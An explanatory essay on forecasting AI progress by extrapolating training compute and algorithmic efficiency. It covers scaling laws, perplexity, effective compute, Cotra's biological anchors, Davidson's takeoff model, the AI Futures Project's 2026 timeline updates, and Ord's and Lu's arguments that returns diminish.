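# Forecasting AI from growth in computing power and in what models learn from data

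## The two trends and the argument built on them

Many forecasters of artificial intelligence measure how fast the inputs to AI systems have grown, extend that growth forward, and infer what future systems will be able to do. They rely mainly on two trends. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, so developers can train larger systems on more data. Researchers have also kept finding ways to reach the same result with less computation since about 2012, when a wave of interest began in neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

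Many forecasters conclude from these trends that AI will keep improving, and often that it will do so faster than laws, institutions and working life can adjust, though not everyone agrees. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes computing power, algorithms and data as the inputs that drive progress. All three have grown exponentially in recent years, and experts disagree about whether this growth will continue.

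### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Something that grows fivefold a year is 25 times its starting size after two years and 3,125 times after five. On an ordinary graph, this growth looks flat at first and then seems to rise suddenly, even though the growth factor never changes. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step is an order of magnitude (a factor of ten), the same growth is a straight line. Forecasters extrapolate exponential growth by extending that line.

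The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double. If it grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^(m/12) in m months. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for m gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

For g = 5 this is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the field, gives the same doubling time for the computation behind leading language models since 2020. Modest differences in g have a large effect over a few years. At 2.5× a year the doubling time is 9 months, and five years of growth multiply computation by about 98 instead of 3,125.

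### What "computing power" refers to

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

The amount of computation used to train a language model is simple to estimate. The model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore put the total at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*,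 trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by both numbers gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take a machine doing a million billion operations a second almost 19 years. The largest training runs have since probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues.

People use "computing power" to mean at least four things, and they often use the growth rate of one in an argument about another. Chip speed is the number of FLOP per second that one processor can perform. Price-performance is the speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, so each FLOP costs less as price-performance rises. The installed stock is the combined speed of all the chips in operation, whereas sales figures measure additions to this stock. Training compute is the total number of FLOP performed in a training run, rather than a speed. It equals the number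 of chips times their peak speed, times the duration of the run, times the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice.

A company can double its training compute by buying twice as many of the same chips, even if chip speed and price-performance don't improve. In Epoch AI's figures, training compute has grown about 5× a year and price-performance only about 1.5×, so most of the growth has come from spending more money rather than from better chips. Whether investors will keep paying is a separate question from whether engineers will keep improving the hardware.

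### What it means to extract information from data

The phrase "extracting information from data" has an exact meaning that goes back to the founder of information theory. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, supplying the right letter after each mistake. The person got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon then rewrote the passage, replacing each correctly guessed letter with a dash. An exact double of the guesser, making the same guesses, could rebuild the original from the dashes and remaining letters, because the double's knowledge of spelling, idiom and grammar would supply the rest.

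Shannon measured the saving in bits, or binary digits. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would take 4.7 bits to record. Knowing how common each letter is brings that down to 4.14 bits, and knowing which letters tend to follow which brings it to 3.56. A reader who can draw on the previous hundred letters needs only about one bit per letter. The record gets shorter because it can leave out the patterns the predictor has learned.

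A language model does the same job with tokens, but it gives a probability to every possible next token instead of making a single guess. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, recording that token takes −log2 p bits. Greene's *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) calls this quantity the surprisal and notes that standard coding methods can encode even a long text to within a couple of bits of its total surprisal. Better prediction therefore makes the file smaller. The person who unpacks the file needs a copy of the model, just as Shannon's scheme needs the double.

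For example, a text begins "The rain had stopped, so she" and continues "closed her umbrella". Two models give these probabilities to the last three words.

| Next word | Model A | Bits | Model B | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| closed | 1/32 | 5 | 1/16 | 4 |
| her | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| umbrella | 1/16 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 12 | | 6 |
| Loss (average bits per word) | | 4 | | 2 |
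| Perplexity | | 16 | | 4 |

The loss is the average number of bits per word, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss. Model A's perplexity is 16, so it is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 16 equally likely words; model B's is 4. Because the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the two measures carry the same information, and researchers also call the loss log-perplexity (or cross-entropy). They often use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats. Model B's loss of 2 bits is 1.39 nats, and its perplexity is still 4.

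Model B does only slightly better than model A on "closed", since many things can happen after rain. Its advantage comes from the later words, which are easier to predict from context. It could not have gained this advantage by giving every possible word a high probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If model B had put nearly all its probability on "opened" and left only 1/1024 for "closed", that one word would have contributed 10 bits and raised its total to 12, the same as model A's.

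Researchers measure loss on text the model has not seen, because a model can score well on its training text by memorising it. They also use far more than three words. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens for testing. Even so, scores from different developers are not directly comparable. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the result depends on the test data and on how the developer splits text into tokens.

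### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaling laws

Pretraining, the first stage of training, is the exercise above on an enormous scale. The developer starts with random parameters, runs text through the model, computes the loss on each next token, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the true token more likely. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months for a leading model, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Since the loss is the compressed length per token, pretraining is a search for a good compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) sets out this equivalence formally.

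In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces whole outputs, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and training makes similar outputs more likely. The score may reflect human judges' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code works or a mathematical answer is right. Text-prediction loss does not capture what this stage adds, and how much that matters is disputed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that also disclosed OpenAI's own loss figures, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the later methods mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining creates. Mowshowitz thinks a measure of pretraining alone misses at least half the picture. Some evidence from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, supports Mowshowitz. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) estimates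 that these models gain ability about half as fast as the best of their kind even when their perplexity stays the same.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size and amount of data. Researchers train many small models, plot the losses, and fit a curve that they can extend to models not yet built. Kaplan and colleagues did this first for language models, with networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that when a developer divides the compute budget well between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. Under this law, if compute grows exponentially, loss falls by a steady percentage each year. The law does not show how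 much a reduction of a few percent improves a model's abilities.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a more detailed formula to over 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of compute removes it. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Enlarging the model without adding data shrinks only the second term.

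These fits are less reliable than the word "law" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, which for ten times the compute is about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, and used over four times the data with the same compute budget. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. They traced part of the earlier error to a training schedule that made short runs look worse than they needed to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the predictions of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also get worse the further one extrapolates beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it.

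### Effective compute

The Chinchilla result is also a clear example of software progress, meaning a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the better balance between model size and data, without any improvement in chips, cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time. Researchers call such a factor a compute-equivalent gain.

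Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying training compute by the cumulative gain from software progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and over the same years the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives 7.5 million, which they interpreted as how many times more compute the methods of 2012 would have needed to produce the systems of 2018. They called the estimate speculative, and it does make the bold assumption that an efficiency gain from one image-recognition task applies to the largest experiments of every kind. They thought 25 was probably too low, partly because efficiency in machine translation had improved about 60-fold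 in three years.

Because the factors multiply, effective compute grows faster than either input. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and software progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Effective compute then grows 15× a year, doubling about every 3.1 months.

Effective compute, the product of the two trends, assumes that software gains are a single factor, the same for small models and large ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but acknowledges that this assumption may not hold, and that researchers may improve faster at reproducing old abilities with less compute than at producing new ones. In the extrapolations of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations whose benefits increase with scale, the transformer network design and Chinchilla's rebalancing, account for 88% of the measured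 efficiency gains, counted in orders of magnitude. If that is right, the two trends are partly the same trend, and a slowdown in compute would also slow measured software progress.

### The argument in four links

With these terms the argument is short:

1. Compute keeps growing: developers will go on using exponentially more of it to train their best models.
2. Models keep learning more per unit of compute, so effective compute grows faster still.
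3. Capability follows: as models predict data better and go through further training, they become able to do more of what people do.
4. Society adapts more slowly than capability rises.

The claims about compute and software support each other because faster growth in one can offset a shortfall in the other, unless software gains depend on scale in the way just described. The claim about capability infers what a system can accomplish in the world from a measurement on text, and no scaling law for loss establishes that inference.

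The claim about society compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of social adaptation, so evidence about AI alone cannot settle it. Hernandez and Brown note that about 30 years passed between the start of the information-technology era and the point when more than half of American homes had a personal computer. People have taken up AI much faster. But social adaptation here means changes in laws, institutions, firms, skills and habits, and a technology can have a billion users before much of that has happened. Bengio and colleagues describe one reason for the delay, the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may choose badly, while one that waits may leave people exposed to harm.

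Critics of the argument disagree about which step fails. Some expect shortages of data, energy or capital to end the growth in compute, and others expect the training methods to stop producing improvements. Some accept every projection about inputs but doubt that success on tests will carry over to ordinary work, or think that institutions can keep up because firms take years to put a new ability to use. Other forecasters think the argument is too cautious, because AI systems that do AI research could speed up the software gains it depends on.

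## The case for forecasting AI by extrapolating computing power

Some forecasters start from computing power because they can measure it. Training compute has a unit, and outsiders can estimate it from a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. By contrast, experts who disagree about how close AI is to doing a scientist's job have little to check their opinions against, because there is no unit for that. In a guide to the best-known forecast of this kind, Epoch AI describes compute as a key bottleneck on AI progress, and so as a concrete proxy for the vaguer question of when very powerful AI will arrive.

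The growth has also been steady, and some of it is visible in advance, because developers must order chips and build data centres well before a training run. Performance has tracked computing power closely enough for developers to plan around it. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI company.

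On this view, a forecaster doesn't need to know which technical ideas will succeed, only that their combined effect will stay near the trend. But to predict a date, the forecaster must also estimate how much compute a given AI capability requires.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most influential attempt at that estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To do so, she estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with the techniques of 2020, and when a developer could afford them.

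Nobody had trained a transformative system, so Cotra looked to biology, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Each "anchor" is a hypothesis about which biological quantity best indicates the compute needed to train such a system, and Cotra assigned each one a probability.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
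| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with examples lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all our ancestors' nervous systems, about 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
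| None of these | All the anchors are too low | 10% |

The lifetime figure comes from multiplying a brain's estimated 10^15 FLOP per second by roughly a billion seconds. Cotra gave it little weight because neural networks have usually needed far more experience than people.

The neural-network anchors carry 65% of the probability between them. For these, the training requirement is a product:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

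Cotra assumed a network that does somewhat more computation per second than a brain, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need. The length of each example in seconds, called the horizon length, depends on how long a system must act before its trainers can tell whether it acted well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while a business plan may take months to judge. Using round figures of about 10^16 FLOP per second and 10^15 examples, training would take 10^31 FLOP if each example lasts one second and 3.6 × 10^34 FLOP if each lasts an hour.

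The second half of the method projects spending, price-performance and software progress. A simplified version uses values close to Cotra's. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years until 2040, and then grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. A dollar buys 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Every two and a half years, price-performance doubles and the compute needed for a given result halves.

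| Year | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Training compute | Software gain since 2020 | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 4× | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^30 | 256× | 1.2 × 10^33 |
| 2048 | $229 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 5.4 × 10^31 | 2,350× | 1.3 × 10^35 |

If transformative AI needs 10^35 FLOP with 2020 techniques, which is near the middle of Cotra's distribution, the lines cross between 2047 and 2048. A requirement of 10^34 moves the crossing to about 2044, and 10^36 moves it to about 2051. Cotra's full calculation carries a probability distribution through each step and lets the hardware and software gains eventually level off. It produces a probability for each year, with a median around 2050.

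The blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing the AI boom but concludes that its predicted date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. One reason is that training compute in the table grows less than 2× a year after 2025, whereas actual growth since 2020 has been about 5× a year.

The method's defenders never relied much on the exact year it gave. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called it the most informative forecast available. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms of it, but argued in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it was valuable because it limited the plausible range. For example, the evolution anchor uses the 10^41 FLOP needed to repeat all of evolution's computation. That is a very wasteful way to produce intelligence, so it would be surprising if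 developers who could afford that much compute still needed more. I think this is the most durable part of the method, though it assumes that compute is what's missing.

### Adding AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's projection leaves out the possibility that AI systems will speed up research before they become transformative. Tom Davidson built a model around this possibility in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100%.

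The answer depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train the 100% system than the 20% system, and on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess for the gap was about four orders of magnitude, which developers would cover in 3.4 years if effective compute grew 15× a year. But in Davidson's model, the growth rate rises along the way. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, describes a feedback loop in which better AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up hardware and software research, and all of these lead to better AI.

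A simple example shows why the acceleration comes late. Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do some of the work instantly. If AI does 20 hours of it, people need 80 hours for the rest and the project goes 1.25 times as fast. If AI does 90 hours of it, people need only 10 and the project goes ten times as fast. The last few tasks matter most because, until AI can do them, the project has to wait for people to finish them.

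Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows. Whether AI research could accelerate without more hardware therefore depends heavily on how much efficiency improves with each doubling of cumulative research effort.

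Davidson expected the move from 20% to 100% to take about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Even smooth progress could leave very little time to react. The three-year figure is only as reliable as the guess about the gap between those two levels. At 15× growth a year, a gap of two orders of magnitude takes 1.7 years to close and a gap of six takes 5.1.

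Software gains that depend on scale are a problem for this model. If better algorithms have helped mainly because companies were also using more compute, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make less progress than the historical record suggests. Davidson accepts this point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) but thinks the effect is small. In his invented example, an algorithm is 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Anyone who compares methods across that range will credit software with gains that came partly from scale. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months, when the scale has barely changed, so their estimates contain little of this error. These practices are private, and he asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

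### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler version of the argument and reached a much earlier date. He wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Aschenbrenner based his forecast on past models instead of estimating a requirement from biology. He compared the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler's and those of GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student's. He then counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute between the two models and checked whether a similar increase lay ahead. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding about another half. At those rates, effective compute grows about tenfold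 each year, or about 10,000-fold in four years.

Aschenbrenner also included "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use more of the ability it already has. A chatbot that must answer at once can do less than the same model with tools, time to reason and permission to carry out a long task. These gains are harder to express as a multiple of compute, so including them makes the count less exact. But leaving them out would miss much of the difference between a chatbot and an agent, which carries out tasks by itself.

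It is easy to check how fast inputs such as computing power have grown, but hard to check how much ability that growth has produced. Comparing models to schoolchildren gives a rough sense of their progress, but it doesn't measure ability on a scale, and another 10,000-fold increase may not produce a jump of the same size. Cotra's anchors at least propose a reason why a particular amount of compute would be enough.

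### How the growth rates change the date

All three approaches project effective compute, so their dates depend on its growth rate. At the 15× a year used above (5× from compute and 3× from software), effective compute grows about 3,400× in three years. If software contributes only 1.5×, annual growth is 7.5× and the three-year total is about 420×. The time needed to reach a given target is:

years = ln(target multiple) / ln(annual growth factor)

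The table applies this to two possible targets, measured from the effective compute of today's best models.

| Compute growth per year | Software gain per year | Effective compute after 3 years | Years to 1,000× | Years to 1,000,000× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× | 3× | 3,375× | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 5× | 1.5× | 422× | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 53× | 5.2 | 10.5 |

Cutting the annual software gain from 3× to 1.5× makes the three-year total eight times smaller, but it delays the nearer target by less than a year. The delay is longer for more distant targets, so the exact growth rates matter more to people who think transformative AI needs far more compute.

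Fast growth also reduces how much a mistake about the requirement changes the forecast date. At 15× a year, underestimating the requirement tenfold makes the forecast only ten months too early. At 3.75× a year, as in the last row, the error is 21 months, and in the later years of the simplified Cotra projection it is about four years. This is a good reason to take the approach seriously even if its estimates of the requirement are crude. But the benefit lasts only while growth stays fast, and an error of six orders of magnitude will still shift the date by years.

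### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, runs the most detailed current model in this tradition. It simulates AI research as a feedback loop. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can automate and how skilled it is at choosing and interpreting experiments (its "research taste"). Both affect how fast research raises software efficiency, which in turn raises effective compute. In the simulation, AI automates coding, then research taste, and then does the research itself and improves rapidly.

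The model still needs a starting requirement, which the group sets for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways to set this requirement. One is to extrapolate time horizons, where a time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. Another is to use AI companies' revenue. They prefer the third, coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

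A simplified version of the uplift method fits in one line. If U is the present uplift, U* is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and the quantity U − 1 doubles every d months, then:

months remaining = d × log2[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median values in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2×, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20×. The uplift above 1× must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the threshold is reached in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings the date forward to November 2027. If the present uplift is only 1.2× and the other values stay the same, the date is May 2029. An uplift of 1.2× is the top of the range in a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, but METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less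 likely to take part.

The authors' overall forecasts varied even more. Their median dates for an Automated Coder, if companies moved as fast as technically feasible, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070. The three used the same model and had much the same evidence, so most of the difference between their forecasts came from judgement about the inputs.

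### The forecasts of November 2026

Three months later, the group changed its dates sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

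Their biggest reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元, 2026, *前OpenAI研究员改口*) reported that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

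That is a larger effect than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs compute for experiments, so faster researchers soon spend more of their time waiting for results. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in August, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues therefore compared several ways of extending the new evidence.

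| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | The recent, faster rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per unit of ability | The growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale of model ability | July or December 2027 |
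| Davidson's toy model | Software research that keeps accelerating without more hardware | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Only the simulations that reach a 1.7× acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes further automation, which most of the simpler methods ignore. Its date moves later if the simulations must also match an acceleration of only 1.2× in May 2026, because this requirement excludes many of the fastest ones.

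The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than agreement between six independent estimates would be. Several use METR's estimate or information from Anthropic, so an error in either would shift several dates together. METR made clear that the 80% share is a guess. The forecasters published quickly and allowed that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. They could not firmly explain why their earlier model had failed. Still, their August forecasts were wrong because they expected too little acceleration, and the direct evidence from inside a leading company is better than anything Cotra or Davidson had.

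METR's findings also complicate the case for extrapolating compute. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, though the public version of its report omits the supporting evidence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project expected compute growth to slow. The project's early dates depend mainly on AI speeding up software progress, as in Davidson's model.

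### OpenAI's expectations for 2027

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects something similar in pretraining. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026), he expects AI itself to contribute to the discoveries. He is describing a possibility rather than making a dated forecast, but he has direct knowledge of OpenAI's unreleased work.

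Pachocki also expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's internal test falls to about 0.68–0.70. A model at about 0.76 had already begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The timing depends on which trend one extends. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The newer rate is based on less than a year of models and, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

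## The case that growing inputs will bring slower gains

A forecaster can accept every growth rate in the previous section and still doubt the dates extrapolated from them. Training compute may keep growing fivefold a year while each increase improves AI less than the last, or while the best results become too expensive for ordinary use. Most people who argue this still expect AI to transform the economy, but later than those dates.

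### The price of a lower loss

Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, dividing the loss by k takes k^20 times the compute, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that this is a very poor return. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, compute must rise as the 20th power of accuracy, and data as the 11th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the computation needed to solve it grows as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

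The million-fold figure applies to the whole loss because Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no minimum loss. If there is a minimum, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the power law applies only to the reducible loss above it, and halving the whole loss may be impossible.

If effective compute grows 15× a year, the loss under Kaplan and colleagues' law falls by 12.7% a year and halves in about five years. At 5× a year, it falls by 7.7% a year and takes almost nine years to halve. The absolute gains shrink each year. Starting from a loss of 3, growth of 15× a year lowers it by 0.38 in the first year and 0.22 in the fifth. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the industry had already paid for one halving, which took a million-fold increase in compute. The next halving would need another million-fold increase, and at the one after that, he said, "probably it's game over".

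Ord also argues that better algorithms have not changed this pattern. They cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but the curve stays just as steep. That may be too pessimistic, because some researchers have found that the transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing help more at larger scales. If they're right, these advances improved the exponent too.

The main reply is that the loss need not halve, because a small fall in the average can reflect a large improvement on the few words that take real understanding. The fall in log-perplexity that Pachocki links to further transformative capabilities, from about 0.76 to 0.70, is only 8%. If Kaplan and colleagues' exponent held on that test, the drop would take (0.76/0.70)^20, or about five times the compute, which is roughly a year's growth. But this estimate is very sensitive to how much of the loss comes from text that is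 inherently unpredictable. If that part were 0.50, the same exponent would give (0.26/0.20)^20, or about 190 times the compute.

Ord accepts part of this reply. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the previous model, and people could easily see the improvement. He also thinks that real-world effects may scale much better than loss does. A company could rationally pay a thousand times more for a system that could do half the world's work. Diminishing returns in loss therefore don't show that progress will slow, but they show how much it depends on ever-larger inputs.

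### How fast efficiency must improve

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) works out what happens if those inputs stop growing. Lu separates the computation in a scaling law from the energy and hardware needed to perform it. Developers can get more computation from the same resources through better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, and software that keeps chips busy.

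Suppose a developer has the same resources every year, and efficiency doubles β times a year. After t years, the reducible loss as a fraction of its starting value is:

X(t) = [1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2)]^(−κ)

The square bracket is the compute accumulated so far, as a multiple of the starting amount. κ is the scaling exponent, which Lu sets at 0.063. The formula gives these values:

| Efficiency doublings per year | Reducible loss after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
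| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89% | 86% | 83% |
| 0.5 (one every two years) | 85% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.75 (one every 16 months) | 82% | 69% | 50% |

The middle rate resembles Moore's law, the chip industry's long-standing expectation of regular doublings. The fastest is Hernandez and Brown's estimate for image classifiers. Both are far slower than the recent pace of AI.

Once efficiency has been growing for a few years, the formula simplifies. To make the reducible loss fall by a fraction r each year, efficiency must double at this rate:

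β = −log2(1 − r) / κ

A 5% annual fall requires about 1.2 doublings a year, or one every ten months. A 10% fall requires 2.4, or one every five months.

Those rates are high, but the growth rates used earlier would roughly meet them. If price-performance grows 1.5× a year and software progress contributes 3×, a fixed budget buys 4.5 times as much effective compute each year. That is 2.2 doublings, enough to reduce the reducible loss by about 9% a year. If budgets also grew, so that effective compute rose 15× a year, the loss would fall by 16% a year. On these figures, freezing budgets would slow the improvement by about two-fifths. If software contributed only 1.5×, the loss would fall by 5% a year on a fixed budget.

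Lu doesn't predict that progress will stall. The paper cites one much faster trend, a 280-fold fall over two years in the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The price halved an average of 4.1 times a year, though this is the cost of using a model rather than training one.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, but much of the recent progress has come from later stages. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers can then use more compute for the reinforcement learning or for inference (running the finished model), by letting the model reason for longer.

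Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning compute, using charts that OpenAI published with its models. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for high-school students, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute. With 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the gain for the same multiple of compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate. Across o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score on another version of the exam from about 26% to 88%.

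Ord then compared both with pretraining, using two earlier estimates that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute.

| Where the developer adds compute | Increase needed to match a jump such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 100× |
| Inference | 1,000× |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000× |

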